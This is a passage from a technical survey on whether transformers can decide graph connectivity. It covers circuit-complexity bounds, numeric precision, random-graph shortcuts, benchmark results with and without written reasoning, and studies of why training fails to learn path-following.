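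A counting argument does prove that a model of fixed size cannot answer some questions about graphs of fixed size, but the result is not useful because it does not identify any of those questions. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so one architecture of this size has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) different settings. Graphs with ten labelled vertices have 45 adjacency bits, so there are 2^(2^45) yes-or-no questions about them, and 2^45 is about 3.5 × 10^13. For most of these questions, therefore, no setting of the weights gives the correct answer on every ten-vertex graph. Connectivity is not one of them, because the doubling construction solves it for ten vertices with 26 layers.

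Constructions are more informative about realistic sizes than lower bounds are. Besides their result that 32 layers are enough for connectivity on 128 vertices, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 32 layers can recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to about 440,000. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and following a path through a five-row graph, given as a list of permutations, needs only five states. Ordinary models can therefore solve this problem at ordinary lengths, even though no constant-depth transformer can solve it at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1.

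### 16-bit numbers and 32-bit sums

Current hardware commonly stores activations in 16 bits but adds up products in 32-bit floating point, then rounds the total to 16 bits. With bfloat16, the stored numbers have 8 significant bits and the running totals have 24.

For inputs of unlimited length, this is still constant precision with rounding after every addition, so AC0 is the right class. Software often adds the terms in blocks, but the class stays the same if the blocks have a fixed size and the software adds their totals one after another. A lookup table can compute each block's total, and Li and colleagues' argument then applies to the sum of the totals.

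At realistic lengths, however, the rounding hardly matters. A sum of ones in 32-bit floating point stops growing only at 2^24. Suppose a head gives every position the same score, and the value is +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge. Up to that length the sum is exact, and it is positive only when more than half of the possible edges are present. Rounding to 16 bits preserves the sign, because floating-point numbers are closely spaced near zero. The head can therefore compute majority exactly for graphs with up to 5,793 vertices. The earlier limit of 32 vertices for bfloat16 applied to averages close to one half, where neighbouring numbers are much farther apart.

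If the software rounds the attention weights to bfloat16 before adding them, the sum is guaranteed to be exact only up to about 65,000 positions. The result is stored in bfloat16 coordinates, each of which can represent every whole number only up to 256, so a model that needs a larger exact count has to spread it over several coordinates.

TC0 is therefore the better description of a model's arithmetic for inputs of up to about 16 million positions. This range includes the context windows of about a million tokens that LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists for recent models. Beyond it, adding a single item no longer changes a running total, and AC0 becomes the better description. At shorter lengths the AC0 simulation still exists, but its depth depends on the number of possible totals, which is about four billion for 32-bit numbers. The AC0 lower bounds therefore place no practical limit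 on the model at these lengths, and the only remaining limit for connectivity is the one that assumes TC0 ≠ L.

### Typical random graphs

Connectivity is hard in the worst case, but on ordinary random graphs a very shallow check for vertices with no edges almost always gives the right answer. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1959 that a random graph with n vertices and edge probability p goes from almost certainly disconnected to almost certainly connected as p rises past about (ln n)/n. Near this threshold, a disconnected graph nearly always has a vertex with no edges.

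For n = 100, the threshold is about 0.0465, which gives an average of 4.6 edges per vertex. A particular vertex is isolated if all 99 of its possible edges are missing, so the expected number of isolated vertices is 100 · (1 − 0.0465)^99, or about 0.90. A graph can also be disconnected without having an isolated vertex, most often because two vertices are joined only to each other. The expected number of such pairs is

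4,950 · 0.0465 · (1 − 0.0465)^196 ≈ 0.02.

A graph with such a pair often has an isolated vertex as well, so the check "connected if and only if no vertex is isolated" is wrong on only about 0.8 per cent of graphs at the threshold.

| Edge probability p, for n = 100 | Expected isolated vertices | Graphs with no isolated vertex | Connected graphs | Check is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0387 | 2.0 | 14.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
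| 0.0465 | 0.90 | 41.5% | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.0800 | 0.026 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.003% |

The first row is close to the worst case for the check. A depth-two circuit can perform the check with 101 gates. An OR gate for each of the 100 vertices tests whether that vertex has an edge, and one AND gate combines the results. At the threshold, the check's error rate falls roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n, so it is only about 0.1 per cent for 1,000 vertices. High accuracy on random graphs is therefore not evidence that a model can follow paths.

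### Graphs that stay hard on average

Other distributions rule out shortcuts of this kind. Abbe and colleagues point out that one can turn any product of permutations into a product of random ones without losing the answer. For permutations σ₁, …, σₘ of five objects and random permutations r₀, …, rₘ,

σ₁σ₂⋯σₘ = r₀⁻¹ · (r₀σ₁r₁⁻¹) · (r₁σ₂r₂⁻¹) ⋯ (rₘ₋₁σₘrₘ⁻¹) · rₘ.

Each factor in brackets is random, but the added permutations cancel. In a five-row graph, this means shuffling the names of the five vertices within each column.

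Suppose the ends of the rows are joined so that the m columns form a ring, and that, as in Barrington's construction, the graph is either one cycle of 5m vertices or five cycles of m vertices. Each graph in a test set can be generated by tossing a coin to choose the type and then drawing a random ring of that type. Every vertex has exactly two edges, so checking for isolated vertices is no better than guessing.

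If TC0 ≠ NC1 for non-uniform circuits, no family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can stay even slightly above 50 per cent accuracy on these graphs as m grows. A family that was right on 51 per cent of them at every size could be used to solve every ring, including the hardest, as follows.

1. Take any ring of one of the two types and shuffle the names within each column many times. Renaming vertices does not change connectivity, and each shuffle gives a uniformly random ring of the same type.
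2. Run the circuit on every shuffled copy in parallel.
3. Count how often it answers "connected". On average, this happens 2 percentage points more often if the ring is a single cycle, so enough copies reveal the type.

Majority gates can do the counting, and the number of copies needed is polynomial, so the combined circuit would solve an NC1-complete problem in constant depth. He and colleagues use the same kind of shuffling to show that threshold circuits can do no better than chance on random products of even permutations.

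This result shows that the theorems cannot all be dismissed as applying only to the worst case, but even it does not limit a particular model at n = 100, where the ring has only 20 columns. Whether the limit matters for a real graph depends on the graph's structure. In many social networks most distances are short, so a search of fixed length answers most questions, whereas street networks contain long paths.

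### Deployed models in a single pass

Many language models fail without written reasoning on graphs much too small for the theorems to explain their failure. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a random list of equalities between variables and asked whether two given variables must be equal. This is st-connectivity in an undirected random graph, with up to 144 vertices in their tests.

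At 144 vertices, the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on more than 90 per cent of questions at the worst edge probability. Its error rate was also above 80 per cent just above the connectivity threshold, where about 99 per cent of random pairs are connected and answering "yes" every time would have been almost perfect. The error rate was about 4 per cent for variables joined by a single edge, 58 per cent at distance two and 85 per cent at distance three. An AC0 circuit of depth two can find every path of these lengths, so the model failed on problems that even very shallow circuits can solve.

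Two other findings by Zheng and colleagues suggest that training matters more than circuit depth here. Gemini 3 Flash, which they class as a non-reasoning model, never exceeded an error rate of about 22 per cent. Models also did much better when the prompt described the task as a graph problem instead of as abstract logic, although the two are mathematically the same.

He and colleagues found a similar gap in open-weight Qwen3 models. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed the effect of each rotation on every orientation, and asked for the final orientation after a series of rotations. This amounts to following labelled arrows through a graph with 60 vertices. Without a chain of thought, no model was right more than 3 per cent of the time, even with only four rotations. The models did equally badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, which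 a threshold circuit can easily do.

Newer models can follow longer chains. In 2024, Abbe and colleagues found that GPT-4 did little better than guessing when it had to compare people's heights by combining three or more statements and answer only yes or no. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent on a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. If each round doubles the number of steps covered, a model can follow ten steps in four rounds, so this result is compatible with a fixed number of layers. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* estimates that Astra can handle factual questions with about four or five steps, and that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle questions with two or three.

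Part of the improvement may come from the architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, another name for looping. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, explains that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. The theorems therefore still apply if the number of repetitions is fixed. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

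*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises a possible exception. The KV cache holds the vectors that later positions use when they attend to earlier ones. If a position's first pass could draw on vectors from the last pass at earlier positions, the number of sequential steps could grow with the length of the input, and the constant-depth theorems would then no longer apply.

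### Written reasoning and code

A chain of thought takes a model out of the single-pass setting, and the measured gains are large.

| Task | Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity of two vertices, n = 144, worst edge probability | DeepSeek-V3.2 | under 10% | about 99% |
| Four rotations among 60 orientations | Qwen3-32B | at most 3% | 62% |
| Nine graph tasks, 31 to 50 vertices | Qwen3-8B | 10% | 63% |

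The last row comes from *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses graphs from real data, including street networks, flight routes and Wikipedia links, for tasks such as finding the size of the largest clique or the longest shortest path. The scores are based on the answer a model gives most often over several attempts.

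Reasoning models still make mistakes, but the single-pass theorems cannot explain them. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 0.04 per cent at distance three to 0.78 per cent at distance seven, roughly doubling with each extra edge. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell below 50 per cent accuracy on graphs with more than 120 vertices. They attribute this to errors in carrying out individual steps, poor memory for the graph and redundant reasoning. They also found that the models spent much of their reasoning on checks that rarely helped.

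Performance also falls as the prompt gets longer. OpenAI's Graphwalks benchmark tests models on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting vertex. For prompts under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats' *Graphwalks BFS (<128k)* lists scores of 94 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 93 per cent for GPT-5.4. For longer prompts, LLM Stats lists 80 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. On Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, another set of graph questions, GPT-5.4 has the highest score, at 84.5 per cent.

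A model that can run code avoids most of this work. A program of a few dozen lines can decide whether a graph with a million edges is connected, and its length does not depend on the graph. If the graph is in a file, the program can read it directly, and the model never has to follow a path. If the graph is in the prompt, the model has to copy the edges into the program, which takes many tokens, but each token requires only a simple lookup.

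### Which inferences are valid

The theorems support conclusions about how the resources a model needs grow with the size of its input. They rarely explain a particular mistake, and they do not guarantee that a model will succeed on tasks that shallow circuits can solve. In the table, "single-pass model" means a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose feed-forward steps can be computed by threshold circuits.

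| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No single-pass model decides connectivity on graphs of every size. | yes, if TC0 ≠ L | threshold circuits can simulate the model |
| As graphs grow, a model needs more layers, more written steps or sequential work elsewhere. | yes, if TC0 ≠ L | the theorem does not give the size at which a particular model fails |
| A model failed on a 20-vertex graph because connectivity is outside TC0. | no | 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices |
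| A model with 16-bit activations cannot compute majority. | no | 32-bit sums can count up to about 16 million |
| A model is right on 99 per cent of random graphs, so it can follow paths. | no | a check for isolated vertices does as well |
| A threshold circuit can solve the task, so a model can do it without reasoning. | no | Qwen3 models failed at adding numbers modulo 60 |
| Connectivity is out of reach for a model that writes out its reasoning or runs code. | no | the theorems cover only a single pass |

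## What happens when transformers are trained on these problems?

Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, which measures the error on training examples. Even when some choice of weights would solve a task, training may stall or find other weights that fit the training examples but fail on different graphs. These failures are due to learning rather than a lack of expressive power.

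### The degree shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices and edge probability 0.08. Given a graph's adjacency rows, the model had to decide for every pair of vertices whether a path joins them. A graph counted as correct only if the model got every pair right. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind, but fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices or two separate cliques of ten. Neither more layers nor an extensive search over training settings helped.

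Two layers are enough for these chains. Ye and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward steps, uses max(0, s)/n instead of softmax to turn a score s into a weight, and appends each layer's result to the old vector instead of adding it. Suppose each vertex's vector records all vertices within distance r. A head can give a positive score to any two vertices whose records overlap, including all pairs within distance 2r. It then copies the other vertex's record, which reaches a further r. Each layer therefore triples the distance covered, so L layers cover 3^L, and two layers cover the nine edges between the ends of a ten-vertex chain.

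The simplified model can do no better if its weights are non-negative. For any such weights, the model fails on some graph with a diameter (the largest distance between two connected vertices) of 3^L + 1. Trained models had the same limit, although training allowed negative weights. Models with two and three layers were more than 99 per cent accurate for vertices up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges. The limit does not hold for every transformer, since a two-layer transformer with wide vectors and unrestricted feed-forward steps can tell one cycle from two at any size.

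Ye and colleagues explain the failure on chains using the fact that renaming the vertices does not change which of them are connected. Non-negative weights that respect this symmetry split into two parts. One part multiplies copies of the adjacency matrix and so follows paths. The other adds up information from all vertices regardless of edges, which produces products of vertex degrees. In a random graph, two vertices of high degree usually belong to the same large component, so the product of their degrees predicts connectivity well. The product does not help in the two-chain graphs, because every vertex inside a chain has degree two, so two such vertices have the same product whether they are in the same chain or in different ones.

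The training graphs determine which part grows. In the theoretical analysis, the model gives two vertices a probability of 1 − e^(−αz) of being connected, where z is their score and α is a positive constant. If they are connected but more than 3^L edges apart, the path-following part gives them a score of zero. The loss is then infinite unless the degree part raises the score, so these pairs push the degree part up. Disconnected graphs push it down, because it also raises the scores of vertices with no path between them. Ye and colleagues prove that the degree part shrinks to zero if the downward push is stronger.

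This suggested leaving out training graphs with a diameter above 9. The same two-layer standard transformer then generalised to the two-chain graphs and did better on the cliques. Keeping a few graphs of larger diameter did no harm, but training only on very easy graphs hurt performance. One-layer models trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 handled short chains but failed on longer ones that were within their capacity.

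The original failure was therefore a failure of learning, but limited expressive power contributed to it. The model could not follow the longest paths in its training set, so it learned a shortcut for them, and the shortcut then led to wrong answers on graphs it could have solved.

Other graph families also have shortcuts. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy after training on grid graphs, but poor generalisation after training on disconnected chains. The suggested reason is that a model can place a grid's vertices in a low-dimensional space where their positions reveal connectivity. For instance, if all the edges in a grid point right or up, one vertex can reach another exactly when neither coordinate decreases from the first to the second.

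### Graphs without local clues

In the cycle task of Abbe and colleagues, a model must distinguish one cycle of 2n vertices from two cycles of n. Every vertex has degree two, so the model cannot use the degree shortcut. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on 512 new graphs per step. The number of steps needed for 95 per cent accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. For n = 7 and above, the smallest model had not learned the task after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs. But on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80 per cent accuracy after about 2,000 steps, and further tests suggested that it was using degrees.

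Abbe and colleagues explain the difference by a task's globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of each token in the whole input, reveal a noticeable amount about the answer. "Noticeable" means that the information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. In the cycle task, a closed cycle of length n would rule out the single long cycle, but it takes n edges to form one. Any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both types of graph, so the globality degree is at least n.

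They conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as inputs grow. They prove the negative half of this conjecture, called the globality barrier, for the three-row graphs mentioned earlier, which form either one cycle of 3n vertices or three cycles of n. On these graphs, gradient descent with polynomially many steps does not noticeably beat guessing. The failure is in learning, since a constant-depth transformer with enough padding can solve this problem.

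The barrier depends on the training graphs as well as the question. Random graphs contain many pairs of vertices joined by a single edge, and that edge alone determines the answer. Training can start with these pairs and extend to longer paths, which may be why the models of Ye and colleagues could solve two-chain graphs that were not in their training data.

Written reasoning does not remove the barrier by itself, because Abbe and colleagues' theorem extends to models that write intermediate tokens but get no training signal about their content. If the training data include suitable intermediate steps, each step can have a low globality degree. When each step built on the state reached in the previous one, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits generalised to between 50 and 55 bits.

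### Learning to search

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next vertex on a path between them. They measured an example's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to choose correctly. Most random graphs have a lookahead of one or two, and a six-layer model trained on 883 million random graphs did badly at a lookahead of five. The same architecture was almost perfect on all the test sets after training on graphs whose lookahead was spread evenly from 1 to 20.

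To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and traced the effects. Each vertex's vector stored a set of reachable vertices, and successive layers merged these sets. This resembles the doubling method, so six layers could in principle cover 2⁶ = 64 steps. But a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 and failed beyond that. Many of its merges combined smaller sets than they could have, since no training example had required larger ones.

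Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share of successful runs fell towards zero as the maximum size increased. For graphs of up to 31 vertices, making the model larger did not reliably help. When the model could write out a depth-first search, it needed only three layers, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. They concluded that future transformers would not learn to search by standard training.

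That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for following a path with no branches, since GPT-6 Astra completes ten-step lookup chains without written reasoning. Later theory has shown that transformers can learn some kinds of search from the right examples. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search if it writes down each vertex it visits. They fix the first layer by hand, so that it copies each edge's source to the token for its target, and train only the second layer's attention scores. One head in the second layer supplies unvisited neighbours as candidates for the next move, and the other supplies a step back.

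The training data come from a single small graph under all relabellings. In this graph, a short path leads to a vertex with several children, which the search visits one by one. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the model learns to search every directed graph with the same number of vertices, N. Its loss on the worst graph shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−(N−1)/N), where t is the training time. The score for moving forward grows about twice as fast as the score for stepping back, so the model backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

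Ma and Sojoudi tested this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs with 16 vertices. By about t = 40, the model chose a correct move in most of them. The last states it learned to handle correctly, at about t = 20,000, had an unvisited neighbour but also an arrow back to the previous vertex, so both heads supported going back. If all the trainable weights start equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

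This result does not cover connectivity in a single pass. The model only has to choose one move at a time, and the training data include the correct moves. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies training without these examples, using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own successful answers. The task is the one with two directed chains and a starting vertex. The model writes vertices until it reaches the end of a chain, and earns a reward if it is the right chain.

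*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that success depends on training examples that start near the end of a chain. If a fixed share of examples start within a constant distance of the end, a one-layer model with simplified attention learns to follow chains of length n in time proportional to n². The theorem also assumes that all other examples start far from the end, although experiments suggest this is unnecessary. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time is exponential in n.

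This is because a model makes many mistakes at first. If it jumps to a random vertex along the way, it is equally likely to finish in either chain, so the reward is random. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forward. Then 59 per cent of attempts that start five steps from the end reach it without a jump, but only about 0.003 per cent of those that start 100 steps away do. At that distance, the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

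The proof assumes that, before reinforcement learning begins, the model is already more likely to step forward than backward. This helps explain how it can learn without guidance on its intermediate steps, while the models in Abbe and colleagues' theorem, which start from random weights, cannot. Training leads the model to take the direct route, although a model that moved back and forth within the correct chain could also score almost perfectly, because the reward does not depend on the length of the answer.

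Experiments with systems of equations show the same dependence on easy examples. Each problem defines variables in terms of one another, and the model must find the value of one of them. The first model in the table is a general language model, and the second had already trained on worked solutions to easier problems of this type.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at level 15 | Model trained on worked solutions, tested at level 20 |
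|---|---|---|
| Only the test level | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Only levels below the test level | 91.6% (levels 1–10) | 78.7% (levels 1–17) |

Both models did better when trained on no examples at the test level than when trained only on examples at that level. Training only on very easy problems also failed. Within each column, the model and its ability to write out its reasoning are the same, so expressive power cannot explain the differences.

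### Parity and sharp minima

Some softmax transformers compute parity, but training rarely finds them for long inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss. Weights that compute parity lie in a sharp minimum, where a slight change in the weights increases the loss steeply.

In Chiang and Cholak's construction, the sign of a number s gives the parity, and for a million bits s is about 10^−12 in size. If a slightly wrong weight adds 10^−6 to s for every input, s is always positive. Layer normalisation then magnifies the error, and the model outputs "odd" every time.

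Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer in their model that computes parity has this problem. Let the output be +1 for even and −1 for odd. For sufficiently long inputs, an arbitrarily small random change to the weights changes the output by a mean squared amount of almost 1 or more, if the vectors are wide enough. A model that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. The theorem gives no such lower bound for majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as √N.

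They also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starting points for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but stayed almost flat and was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the average of all bits. At 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the parity loss suddenly fell. When the model wrote down the parity after each bit, sharpness remained low even for inputs of around 300 bits, because each step then depended on only the previous parity and one new bit.

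The theorem describes the loss around a solution and does not prove that training fails to reach it. Many runs learned parity on up to 30 bits, but that is fewer than the 36 adjacency bits of a nine-vertex graph. The theorem explains more directly why such models fail on longer inputs, where a tiny error in the weights ruins the answer. It covers unmasked transformers with bounded position encodings, so it does not apply to the four-layer parity construction whose encodings grow with position.

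The globality degree does not explain why parity is hard. Its definition includes how many times each token occurs, and the number of ones determines the parity, so parity of the whole input counts as easy. Only the parity of a large unknown subset of the bits counts as hard. The two theories are compatible because Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about models that get almost every answer right, while Abbe and colleagues' conjecture predicts only that a model can learn to do slightly better than guessing, with an advantage that may shrink as inputs grow.

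### Hidden subsets

Transformers learn the majority of a whole input fairly easily, as the experiments described earlier show. In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) study a harder version, where the answer is the majority of k unknown bits out of d, with k proportional to d. They prove that after polynomially many steps of gradient descent, the mean squared error can still be almost 1, about the same as if the model always output 0.

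The theorem cannot be correct as stated. If k = d/2 and d is large, the majority of all d bits agrees with the hidden majority on about 75 per cent of inputs. A model that outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to the overall majority therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.75 before any training.

The mistake is in a lemma about how many k-bit subsets contain at most k/2 ones. The lemma puts the number at almost exactly half of all subsets whenever the input has at least k/2 ones and at least k/2 zeros. But if the input has exactly k/2 ones, every subset contains at most k/2 ones. Repairing the lemma would not be enough to make the argument apply to ordinary training, because the proof uses approximate gradients chosen to hide the subset.

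This kind of argument works better for parity, since the parity of all the bits gives no information about the parity of a smaller hidden subset. For majority, there is still no valid proof that gradient descent fails in cases where attention can express the answer.

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies learning the AND or OR of a hidden subset of the input bits. If the training data also contain the ANDs of pairs of relevant bits, a single attention head can learn the AND of the whole subset in one gradient step. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also prove that without the pairwise ANDs, no efficient learner can identify the relevant bits, even from exponentially many examples.

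The second result provides little evidence about transformers, because any learner that saw the same examples would have difficulty finding the relevant bits. The AND of 50 random bits is 1 for only about one in 10^15 inputs, so almost every training example has the answer 0 and hardly helps to identify the subset. A model can also predict the answer almost perfectly by always outputting 0.

### Architectures compared on graph tasks

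Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues compared transformers with graph neural networks, in which each vertex exchanges information only with its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of both at deciding connectivity on the GraphQA benchmark.

| Model | 1,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, GCN | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Graph network, MPNN | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Graph network, GIN | 93.8% | 94.0% |
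| Transformer, 60 million parameters | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Pretrained transformer, 11 billion parameters | 98.4% | – |

A hundred times as much data hardly helped the graph networks, which suggests that their architecture limited their scores. The small transformer gained five percentage points from the extra data, so its lower score with 1,000 examples was at least partly a failure of learning. The larger transformer did well with 1,000 examples, but it had already trained on large amounts of text. None of these scores shows whether a model follows paths, because a shortcut based on node degrees can also be accurate on typical graphs.

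Yehudai and colleagues varied depth and width while limiting the number of parameters. On some graph tasks, shallow, wide transformers were as accurate as deep, narrow ones and much faster to train and run. This agrees with their proofs that width can replace depth, although equal accuracy does not show that the trained models use the same methods as the proofs.

Restricting attention to the edges of a graph can make learning much easier. Petersen and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to answer questions about a film database by following up to three labelled edges. When each position could attend only to itself and its neighbours, the model answered 85.4 per cent of three-step questions correctly. When each position could attend everywhere, with an adjustable bonus added to the attention scores for each type of edge, the model answered 12.9 per cent correctly. The gap was smaller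 on one-step questions, at 45.4 against 39.8 per cent.

Large enough bonuses would put almost all the attention on neighbours, closely imitating the restriction. The less successful model could therefore express nearly the same attention pattern, but it did not learn to during training. An ordinary transformer without the bonuses also scored 12.9 per cent on three-step questions, but that comparison is less informative because the model received no encoding of the graph's structure.
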